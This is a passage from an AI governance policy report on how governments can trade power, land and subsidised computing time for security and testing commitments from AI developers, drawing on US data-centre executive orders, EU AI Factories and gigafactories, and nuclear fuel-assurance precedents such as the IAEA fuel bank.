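The two departments also had to include several terms about AI in the leases, to the extent they judged these to be in the public interest. Tenants would follow security standards chosen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, for everything at the site, including model weights. The owner or operator would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to help it evaluate models that anyone developed, ran or stored there. Tenants would also sell the government access to those models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market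 terms. Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do at the site.

These terms would have let officials see much of what happened inside but given them little power to stop it. Under the Federal Register text, the institute could study a model for serious risks. If it found any, nothing in the lease terms allowed it to delay a training run or block a release.

The order also left two gaps. First, it allowed one company to own a data centre while another did the training, but it placed the duty to cooperate with evaluators on the owner or operator. An investment firm that owned a data centre might therefore have signed an agreement about its customer's models, and would have needed a clause in its contract with the customer to make the customer comply. Second, the order did not require weights to stay at the site. Officials choosing among applicants would even consider the applicants'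 plans to commercialise weights developed there.

IFP criticised the order soon afterwards, saying that it had no full plan for faster permits, wrongly excluded gas plants without carbon capture, and set security rules that were too weak. IFP asked the new administration for an order that fixed all three problems.

President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), matches the first two requests but does the opposite of the third. It revokes Order 14141, including all its lease terms about model weights and evaluation.

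| | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get help | Winners of a competition for federal sites | Any AI data centre that needs over 100 megawatts of new power, and some suppliers |
| Money | Tenants pay all costs | Possible loans, grants, tax breaks and purchase agreements |
| Power | New clean power, matched hour by hour | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal all eligible |
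| Model weights | Must meet federal security standards | No rule |
| Testing of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No rule |
| Government access to models | At market terms or better | No rule |

The new order also makes NEPA easier to avoid. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, officials presume that the government does not control the project, so the aid alone does not trigger an environmental review. A developer can now get much of what IFP wanted to trade for security without making any security commitments.

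Officials can still add such promises to a lease under Order 14318. The order tells the Defense Department to consider security when it leases land on military bases, though the concern there is the safety of the base. But a presidential order no longer requires developers to protect their weights. The change took six months. Such reversals create doubts about any long-term offer, which a later section discusses.

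### What happened at the federal sites

The plan to use federal land continued after the change of president. In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 possible sites. By late 2026 it had chosen companies for several of them, but progress was uneven.

The largest project is at Portsmouth, another former uranium enrichment plant, in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 the department announced a 10-gigawatt data centre there, with up to 10 gigawatts of new power generation, mostly gas. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement with the United States, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026). The developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It leases the federal land and has promised to pay for a faster clean-up of the old plant, according to the Russian-language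 ServerNews' *SoftBank построит 10-ГВт ИИ ЦОД и газовую электростанцию*.

In August, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the site. Its lease runs for 20 years, and SB Energy will own and operate the buildings. The chipmaker Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the project. If OpenAI leaves, no other tenant appears and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the shortfall (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

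OpenAI says its contract requires it to pay only for capacity that is ready to use, so it does not pay for buildings that stand idle while they wait for power. SB Energy and its backers bear more of this cost. OpenAI would still lose customers and training time during a year's delay, but its loss can't be calculated simply by multiplying 8 gigawatts by $16 billion.

The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, mainly because they can use existing power equipment. The rest needs new gas plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue until 2032. Even the first part will come after Order 14141's target date for whole data centres to operate at full capacity.

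Paducah is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Department of Energy invited offers in November 2025 and chose Brookfield and NextEra in July 2026. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the expected completion date. Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve the power contract.

Amentum is negotiating over a 1-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River with about 2 gigawatts of generation, which would start with gas and move to nuclear power. MeriTalk reports that the lease under discussion is phased and depends on safety and security reviews.

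Companies submitted proposals for Oak Ridge by the December 2025 deadline, but the Department of Energy had rejected them by August 2026. According to *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, a spokesman said the department would focus on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah. Oak Ridge therefore has no tenant for now, so the strict rules on access and foreign ownership in the Oak Ridge request currently apply to no one.

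None of these four sites had a working AI data centre by late 2026. At Portsmouth, even the agreement with the county was unfinished. County commissioners approved a non-binding outline of the terms on 18 November, and a week later residents spent more than three and a half hours questioning it, according to Tackett (2026), in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*. Residents raised concerns about contamination from the old plant, illness in their families, water and noise.

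Officials have asked for substantial commitments in return for these sites, but most of those announced concern electricity bills and local budgets. At Paducah, the companies will build more generation and storage than the data centre needs and send the surplus to the regional grid. The U.S. Department of Energy's announcement mentions no requirement to protect model weights or to let officials test models, though the final lease could still include one.

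If the Portsmouth lease contains no such duty, the government has missed the kind of opportunity IFP had in mind. OpenAI's share of the campus alone exceeds the 5-gigawatt minimum for a special compute zone. OpenAI also has less reason to accept strict rules in a future zone, because it now has Portsmouth as an alternative.

A federal lease would cover only part of the Portsmouth campus, which also includes private land, according to REBusinessOnline's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. OpenAI rents from SB Energy, so the Department of Energy would have to require SB Energy to pass any security rule on to OpenAI. The rule would also have to cover the private land, or OpenAI could move sensitive work to a building there.

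Pike County's outline (2026) shows how a deal could be graduated, so that each side's obligations grow with the campus. The county proposes to exempt each data-centre building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay about $5.4 million a year for each building in operation, plus $120 million in instalments whether or not any building is running. With all 17 planned buildings, the payments would total $1.5 billion.

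A security agreement could work the same way. The government could release the first 800 megawatts once the developer had passed a basic inspection, and each later stage once a team of government hackers had failed to steal a test file from the buildings already running. Each stage would give the developer a new reason to keep its defences strong, whereas under the all-or-nothing offer that incentive weakens once the power is on. The stages would also make the developer more vulnerable, since by the third or fourth it would have spent billions on a site it could not move.

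### How scarcity changes the bargain

Officials can ask more of developers when power is hard to get elsewhere. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* contrasts the Ohio project with waiting for an increasingly congested regional grid to supply several gigawatts. A site with its own generation may let a developer in that queue start operating years earlier, but it is worth much less to a developer that can connect to a nearby grid with spare capacity.

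Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires data centres and other sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after 2025 to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The purpose is to protect other customers' power supply, so officials could not use it to stop a training run that worried them. But it shows that a state can make companies that badly want its power accept a physical off switch.

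The federal government often does not control the resource that is scarce. State regulators and grid operators decide on most grid connections, and private companies make the turbines. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would give the president more control over the turbines, but would push back buyers who had ordered earlier.

IFP's wider aims also conflict. It wants the country to build power of every kind quickly, but it also wants to offer fast power as a reward for security. If all power is built quickly, developers will no longer need the reward. Order 14318 has already started to speed up permits for every AI data centre above 100 megawatts, whatever its security. Clusters of 5 gigawatts may still be hard to supply, which would leave the government some leverage over the largest projects. Keeping ordinary permits slow would maximise its leverage over a few AI companies,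 but it would also delay hospitals and housing.

Developers can also reconsider the deal when they replace their chips. AI chips last about four years, while a gas plant takes closer to 20 to pay for itself. IFP points out that a company can install its next chips somewhere with cheaper or newer power. A developer that accepted a condition because power was scarce in 2026 may find it unattractive in 2030, unless a long lease keeps the developer in place.

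### Offers outside the United States

Other governments offer similar benefits for other purposes. Britain announced AI Growth Zones in January 2025, beginning with Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The government promised quicker planning decisions and help with grid connections, and later that year it added cheaper electricity for zones in parts of the country with spare power. It chose sites largely for their land and available power, and presented the zones as a way to attract investment and jobs. Developers do not have to submit models to Britain's AI testing institute to get a place in a zone.

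In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It proposed a new law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, that would simplify permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently. IFP's plan would instead speed up American developers' projects in exchange for security against spies.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several local governments in China were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used Nvidia's. Chinese chips need more electricity to do the same work, so the discount offsets the particular cost that the government wants companies to accept. This makes it work as an incentive even though electricity costs little compared with an H100. Officials can also check compliance by looking at the servers, which is much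 easier than finding out whether a foreign intelligence agency could break into them.

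## Public supercomputers and subsidised computing time

Governments that fund supercomputers can offer computing time directly to developers, who then do not have to build their own facilities. In the European Union, start-ups can apply for free time at the AI Factories, a network of 19 centres that combine supercomputers with technical help. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and European governments jointly fund supercomputers, allocates the EU's share of the hours.

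### Applying for time at an AI Factory

Companies choose among three tracks based on how much computing time they need. A fourth track is for researchers and firms in EU-funded projects. The amounts below come from IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech national supercomputing centre. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and a node is a server that usually holds several chips.

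| Track | Amount | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2,400,000 GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| Science and EU projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |

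Playground is for newcomers. According to EuroHPC JU, applicants briefly explain why their project fits the call, and staff then check, in order of arrival, that each project is eligible and technically sound. Fast Lane is for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits each request to one machine. Large Scale applications go through peer review, with two cut-off dates a month.

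Applicants must be based in the EU or another participating country. For machines EuroHPC bought before 2020, those countries include Britain, Israel and Ukraine but not the United States. According to the website of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, start-ups and other small or medium-sized AI firms pay nothing if they use the time for innovation, while larger firms pay for what they use. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that firms with free time avoid having to pay a commercial cloud company for it.

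In return, users agree to acknowledge the machine in their publications, help with events that publicise the results, and submit a report when their time runs out, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Individual calls can add terms, but these general duties don't require a developer to leave its weights on the machine, submit the model for testing or avoid particular uses. Unless a call adds such a rule, a start-up can train a model in Finland and then serve it from a commercial cloud.

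### How much computing a grant buys

By IFP's figures, an Nvidia H100 in constant use costs its owner about $1.35 an hour. At that rate, a Playground grant costs just under $7,000 to supply and the largest Large Scale grant about $3.2 million. A cloud company would normally charge more, because it has to make a profit and some of its chips stand idle.

With the same chip speed and 40% useful work as in the earlier estimate of a training run, the largest grant buys

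2,400,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order, would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 times the maximum grant. Several leading models have since passed that threshold. Even in 2024, Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly 13 times the maximum grant.

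The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using far less, about 2.8 million chip-hours, for the final training of its V3 model, which was among the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024. A maximum grant would have covered most of that run. But DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, and some EuroHPC machines, such as Leonardo in Italy, have slower chips than DeepSeek used. A small, efficient team could still train a respectable model on a public grant, though not one at today's frontier.

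The rules for sharing the machines limit users as much as the hardware does. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) puts the capacity of JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory machine, at about 24,000 H100s. A user with the whole machine could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 120 days. A second European machine in JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

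### Whether small developers come, and whether they stay

A start-up has little reason to refuse a Fast Lane grant. A full grant saves it at least $67,000 in exchange for the time needed to write an application and a report. Its expected loss from outside interference is also small, because it makes few promises and can leave with its model.

Axner (2026), in a presentation on the AI Factories, reported that EuroHPC had awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of 62,000 each. Those totals cover all kinds of research on all EuroHPC machines, so they show demand for computing time but not how many AI start-ups received it. Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, examined the 13 centres chosen before October 2025 and suggested that their impact may depend on how much private companies engage with them.

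Free computing time probably brings small developers into governed facilities, but it does not always move training out of less governed ones. A start-up that would otherwise have rented chips from Amazon moves its training run to a public machine. A start-up that could not afford to rent chips would not have trained its model without the grant, so the grant creates a new model and leaves the amount of training elsewhere unchanged. Industrial policy officials would count both cases as successes, but a government that wanted to see or control more of the existing training would count only the first.

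Totals of projects and hours do not show what users did after their grants ended. A more useful figure would be the share of start-ups still running jobs at the same facility, at full price, a year later. They have little reason to stay, since they can copy their weights to another provider, and a company that grows beyond a small or medium-sized firm has to pay for its time anyway. The need to rework software may slow some departures. LUMI uses AMD chips, so a team that has tuned its code to them has to redo some of that work if it moves to a provider that rents out Nvidia chips.

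### The American, British, Indian and Californian programmes

Other governments offer similar help on different terms. The table uses official figures from 2025.

| Programme | Capacity | Price to users | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (pilot) | Time on government machines, plus company donations | Free | Academics, non-profits and some start-ups with federal grants |
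| Britain's AI Research Resource | About 5,400 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge | Free for approved projects | Researchers and smaller companies |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 chips | About ₹65 ($0.75) an hour, after a subsidy of up to 40% | Start-ups, universities and public bodies |

The American pilot began in January 2024 and had supported more than 400 research teams by late 2025. It suits professors better than companies, because a start-up generally needs a federal grant before it can apply. Britain plans to expand its programme twentyfold by 2030.

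Private data-centre companies own and run most of the chips that India's government subsidises, and the government pays part of the bill for users it approves. This lets the government add capacity quickly, but the companies control the machines day to day. India also makes much larger awards than EuroHPC. In April 2025 the government announced that Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, would get 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, more than seven times the largest AI Factory grant.

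California plans to build a public computing cluster but does not have one yet. Under the 2025 state law that created CalCompute, officials are to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds that work.

### The planned AI gigafactories

The EU's next step is much larger. In July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited groups of companies and public bodies to bid for contracts to build and run up to seven gigafactories, four medium and three large. A medium site must open with the capacity of 25,000 H100s and later grow to 75,000. A large one must grow from 40,000 to 100,000, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

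No gigafactory exists yet, and the competition is running late. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December and then, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, to 30 December. Medium sites have until 4 February 2027. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) and said member states had asked for time to arrange funding and contracts.

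Virkkunen also recalled that the Commission had expected four or five proposals when it first asked for expressions of interest, and received 77. But expressing interest is a much smaller commitment than bidding, which commits a company to spending billions. In November Deutsche Telekom was considering a joint bid but was still wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

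The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reported that the plan calls for up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. Only about €2 billion of the public money is firm, half from the current EU budget and half from member states. The rest depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments have yet to agree on.

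*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the EU to pay for up to 17% of a gigafactory's computing equipment and requires member states to at least match its contribution. If they match it exactly, the public share is at most 34%. The companies pay for the remaining equipment, the buildings and the running costs. A large site can receive up to €1 billion from the EU, but under the 17% limit it would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full amount. EuroHPC JU roughly estimates that an entire gigafactory costs at least €4 to 5 billion, so some sites may receive much less than the maximum.

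The money will pay for computing time over five years at a price agreed in advance, so the companies can show lenders that they already have a reliable customer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a digital-policy think tank, describes this as using public money to guarantee demand, and as a risky way to make Europe more independent.

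Governments may use only a small part of the computing sites they help to build. They have committed at least €400 million to the first phase of each large site that spends enough on equipment to qualify. At a hypothetical price of €2.50 per chip-hour, this would buy 160 million chip-hours over five years, or about 9% of the site's minimum capacity.

They have more formal control than that share suggests. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body of officials from the European Commission and the states that pay. The companies need that body's approval to change the site's ownership or purpose, move critical assets out of the EU, or give access to an outside organisation that raises European security concerns. The company that leads the project must be under European control, and its own staff or the host's must carry out critical operations inside the EU.

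This puts a gigafactory's access and ownership under external governance. The public body has no such veto over a European company's training run, because the regulation leaves operations to the companies. The proposed Oak Ridge leases also lacked a veto over training runs.

### Whether frontier firms would come

The existing programmes offer frontier firms almost nothing. Most of these firms are too large to qualify for free AI Factory time, and the largest grant would save them about $3.2 million. By IFP's figures, a firm with a gigawatt of idle chips gains about $1.3 billion if its power arrives a month earlier. A firm for which weeks matter this much would lose more from the time spent adapting its software to an unfamiliar machine than it would save on computing.

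Gigafactories have enough chips for a large training run, though American projects are far bigger. A large gigafactory needs about 150 megawatts of power for its computers once it is complete, while OpenAI's agreement at Portsmouth covers more than fifty times that amount.

EuroHPC JU nevertheless wants global cloud companies to become *anchor customers*, whose large long-term orders make a site financially viable. To attract them, it lets them run their own services on their part of the machine without meeting the rules on European control and data location. The duty to screen users still covers the whole site, including the part a cloud company resells.

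Public money covers at most about a third of a gigafactory's equipment unless member states pay extra, so the companies that build one need other large customers. The exemption exists because those customers can easily rent elsewhere. The firms with the best alternatives therefore get the lightest rules, as the frontier firm did in the invented example of tiers.

An ambitious European developer with less money might be easier to attract. When governments need their hours for a very demanding job, such as training a large general-purpose model, the operator must try to provide one undivided block of chips. The EU can also hold competitions for free computing time to build "open-frontier" models, though funding limits how many it could support. The 160 million hours in the example above would cover two runs of 10²⁶ operations in five years and leave little for anyone else.

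Winners of those competitions must make their models widely available to European public authorities, researchers and businesses. Under custody, by contrast, the weights would stay inside the facility. EuroHPC JU presents a gigafactory to other users as a place where companies keep exclusive control of their models, and it expects this to attract them.

### Leverage that governments have not used for safety

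Most of the conditions in these programmes concern who may use a machine and where its data may go. Gigafactory operators must follow NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law, when they handle sensitive work such as defence research, and add strong physical protection. These measures should make some thefts harder, but EuroHPC JU does not ask operators to show that they could stop a top-priority attack by a foreign intelligence agency. IFP does ask for this in its special compute zones.

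The gigafactories must also comply with the EU's AI Act. This adds little, because the Act already applies to developers that sell models in Europe, wherever they train them. EuroHPC JU wants operators to offer safety filters and auditing tools as part of their services, but its minimum requirements for a gigafactory do not oblige developers to submit dangerous models for testing before release.

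Britain and the United States have used public computing to support safety research. The British government promised priority access to its AI Research Resource to what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The first call for projects under the American National AI Research Resource pilot favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. Both decisions give safety researchers more computing without changing what other developers have to do.

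European officials could go further without a new law. EuroHPC's governing board decides the conditions for using the EU's hours at a gigafactory. It could, for example, release half of a large grant at once and the other half after independent testers had examined an early version of the model. Each developer would then have a reason to cooperate with the testers mid-project, when any problems they found might still be easy to fix.

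Such a rule would reach the wrong developers if it applied only to the kind of free time that start-ups receive now. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the largest AI Factory grant provides about a third of that. To reach more powerful models, the board would need to attach the rule to much larger grants. Governments would also need to impose similar terms on the commercial customers that use most of a gigafactory, although those customers have the least need to accept them.

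### What long-term serving would require

Most of the programmes help developers train a model but not serve it for years. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits a Large Scale grant to one year. Spread evenly over that year, 2.4 million chip-hours would run 274 chips continuously. A start-up that needed 274 chips to serve its customers would use up the largest grant in twelve months and then need another to keep its product running.

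Serving a model also places different demands on the facility than training one. Supercomputer centres usually put jobs in a queue, which suits training runs but not a service whose customers expect answers in seconds. The developer would need chips reserved day and night, a backup during maintenance, and room to grow if its product became popular. It would also need permission to sell the service. EuroHPC's free hours are for innovation, and a company could hardly claim that years of serving paying customers qualified.

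Gigafactories should be better suited to this, because the regulation requires them to handle large-scale inference as well as training. In the first phase, governments plan to set aside half of their computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones for ready-to-use services, such as models that public offices and small firms can use without AI experts. These services could give operators practice in running models reliably. A developer with its own paying customers would probably need a commercial contract with the operator.

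Subsidising that contract would be expensive. At IFP's H100 costs, a thousand chips for a single start-up would cost about $59 million over five years, before any profit for the operator. A government could instead guarantee the start-up a maximum price and a place in the facility for those five years. This would cost the government little as long as market prices stayed below the maximum, and the start-up could plan beyond the end of its grant.

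## What nuclear fuel supply and technical help achieved

Since the 1950s, governments have offered one another nuclear fuel and expertise on condition that the recipient does not build weapons. Some offers include a *fuel assurance*, a promise of reliable supply meant to make a national fuel plant unnecessary. Guaranteed computing time might similarly make a developer's own cluster unnecessary, although the nuclear offers are made to states rather than firms.

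### The original bargain

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in a speech to the United Nations. Rauf (2015), a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recounts that Eisenhower wanted states to contribute uranium and other nuclear materials to an international agency. The agency would guard this stock and release it for electricity, medicine and farming.

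The IAEA opened in 1957 but never received a stock on that scale. Instead, the United States and other suppliers sent reactors, fuel and training directly to countries that promised to use them peacefully. The agency's main task became *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting checks meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this practice into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to share equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention uranium enrichment. Iran reads it as including a right to enrich, but the United States has long disputed that reading. Because the treaty does not clearly require states to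 give up enrichment, a government that asks another to do so usually has to offer something in return.

Early suppliers had little control over what they had already delivered. Canada built a research reactor in India, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on India's promise of peaceful use. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

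### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to about 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons, and the same centrifuges can do both.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of uranium with a uranium-235 share of f into P kilograms of product with share p, leaving T kilograms of waste with share t. The work required is

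P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Producing one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste. About 74% of that work is complete when the uranium reaches 4%, 92% when it reaches 20%, and 98% when it reaches 60%. A country with a stock of 4% reactor fuel and a working enrichment plant therefore starts with most of the enrichment work for a bomb already done.

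A reactor also needs far more uranium than a bomb. A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of 4% enriched uranium a year, which takes about 105,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that much at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units. A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for nearly 20 bombs a year. Inspectors would probably notice this at a declared plant, but other governments might have only weeks to respond.

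The other route to a bomb is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A supplier can block this route by taking the spent fuel back.

A country with a few reactors rarely saves money by building its own enrichment plant. Rauf noted in 2015 that the world's plants could already produce more than reactors needed. The best civilian argument for a national plant is that foreign suppliers might cut the country off, and a fuel assurance addresses that concern. It doesn't address a government's desire for prestige or for the option of building a bomb, but it may make it harder for such a government to hide its motives. According to *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz argues that a state that can buy fuel reliably has to explain why it would pay for its own plant.

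### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, called for a system that would assure fuel supplies while limiting new enrichment plants. About a dozen proposals followed. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a uranium reserve that the IAEA would own, if other donors gave $100 million more. Other donors had pledged that amount by 2009. Al Bayan lists almost $50 million from the United States, about $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Kuwait, and smaller sums from Norway and Kazakhstan.

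The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. Negotiations with Kazakhstan, the host, then took about three and a half years. The bank received its first uranium in October 2019, almost five years behind the original schedule.

The IAEA's fuel bank now holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Jawerth's IAEA article *Fully Stocked and Operational* equates this to one full load for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three of the smaller reloads that keep a reactor running. By Rauf's count, the commercial market supplies more than 380 reloads a year. The bank could help one country through a dispute with its supplier but could not make up for the loss of a major exporter. It is small partly by design, since the IAEA says it must not distort the market.

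A country can draw on the bank only if it meets four conditions:

- Its supply to a power plant has broken down.
- It cannot get the fuel commercially, from another government or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA and complies with it.
- It signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.

The supply agreement also requires the country to use the uranium only at the plant that has lost its supply. The country may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the IAEA's agreement, and it may reprocess the spent fuel only on terms the agency accepts. Rauf considers these rules stricter than any national export controls.

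But a country does not have to give up enrichment to qualify. The IAEA's board and members insisted that the bank would leave states' rights under Article IV intact. The bank gives a government one less reason to build an enrichment plant but does not penalize it for building one.

The bank's design also shows how hard it is to make an assurance credible. Some supplier states wanted a say over where uranium from their territory could go. If the United States had such a veto, it could cut off a country's fuel for political reasons and then block the bank from replacing it. IAEA officials therefore insisted on uranium without such conditions.

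Transport is another weak point because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The first delivery, from the French company Orano, went by ship to Russia and then by train, and took more than four weeks. Russia and China have signed agreements to let the bank's uranium through, but a country in a dispute with both would have to trust them to honour those agreements.

No country has requested fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank since it opened, according to the bank's operator, quoted in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. A reserve can be useful without being drawn on, as fire insurance is, but this makes the bank's effect on countries' decisions almost impossible to measure, because nobody can point to a country that would have built an enrichment plant without it. The UAE, one of the bank's donors, renounced enrichment ten years before the bank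 held any uranium.

Russia, Britain and the United States have set up their own fuel supply assurances. Russia's reserve at Angarsk opened in 2010 under an agreement with the IAEA. The Diplomat (2019) notes that Russia owns that uranium, whereas the IAEA owns the stock in Kazakhstan. A country worried about Russian pressure would have more reason to trust the IAEA's stock.

### The Emirates give up enrichment

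In the late 2000s, the UAE wanted its first nuclear power plants and had no enrichment industry. In a 2008 policy paper, it said it would buy fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The *Agreement for Cooperation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009) made that policy a legal obligation to the United States. It was the first US nuclear cooperation agreement to do so.

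In return, the UAE could import American reactors, parts and fuel for 30 years, but not enrichment or reprocessing technology. The American promise on fuel is weaker than the UAE's own promise. The United States "shall endeavor" to take whatever steps are necessary and feasible to ensure a reliable supply, but it does not guarantee one.

The order of the steps protected the United States, because the UAE had to accept limits and inspections before it could receive equipment or fuel. The agreement took effect on 17 December 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009), and the ban on enrichment began at once. The UAE also had to bring into force the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, before the United States licensed any exports.

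If the UAE seriously breaks the agreement, the United States can stop cooperating and demand back everything supplied under it and any plutonium made with those supplies. But the United States must pay a fair market price for what it takes, and should give the UAE a chance to correct an accidental breach. Even if the agreement ends, the main controls continue for as long as the material remains in the country.

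Both sides benefited. South Korean companies built four reactors at Barakah, which started commercial operation between 2021 and 2024 and supply about a quarter of the UAE's electricity. The UAE has not built an enrichment plant.

It is less clear how much of this the offer caused, because the UAE had announced its policy before the agreement existed. The agreement's clearest effect was to make that policy harder to reverse. A country that had little use for enrichment accepted the strictest terms, and any voluntary scheme faces this kind of self-selection.

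Saudi Arabia also made a preliminary promise in 2008 not to pursue sensitive nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association. Years of talks followed over whether a full agreement should require it to give up enrichment and reprocessing, a condition often called the "gold standard". The agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 does not include this condition. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by the Gulf states think tank AGSI, says the agreement opens a possible path to enrichment after a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. In place of the Additional Protocol, the agreement has a bilateral inspection arrangement that covers only facilities built under it. At the start of December 2026, the agreement was due to take effect later that month.

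The Saudis had a better alternative to an American deal than the Emiratis appeared to want. Geo News' *US, Saudi Arabia reach landmark civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reports that they had long said they could turn to China or Russia, whose conditions differ. American officials also wanted contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for American companies, and a supplier that badly needs a sale has less power to insist on strict terms.

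The Saudi agreement may also weaken the earlier UAE agreement. In 2009 the United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. That assurance made it easier for the UAE to go first, but the UAE can now cite it to ask for the same path to enrichment as Saudi Arabia.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Iran's power reactor at Bushehr is a test case for fuel assurances because Iran wanted to enrich uranium itself. A West German company began building the plant in the 1970s and left after the 1979 revolution, and Iraq bombed the site during the Iran-Iraq War. In 1995 Russia agreed to complete a reactor of about 1,000 megawatts there. It also considered selling Iran an enrichment plant but dropped the idea under American pressure.

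In 2005 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor, and Iran agreed to send the spent fuel back to Russia after it had cooled. The agreement removed any practical need for Iran to enrich uranium for Bushehr and was meant to keep Iran from obtaining the plutonium in the spent fuel.

Russia held back the first shipment of fuel in 2007, citing a payment dispute, and completed the delivery in early 2008. The reactor started supplying electricity in 2011.

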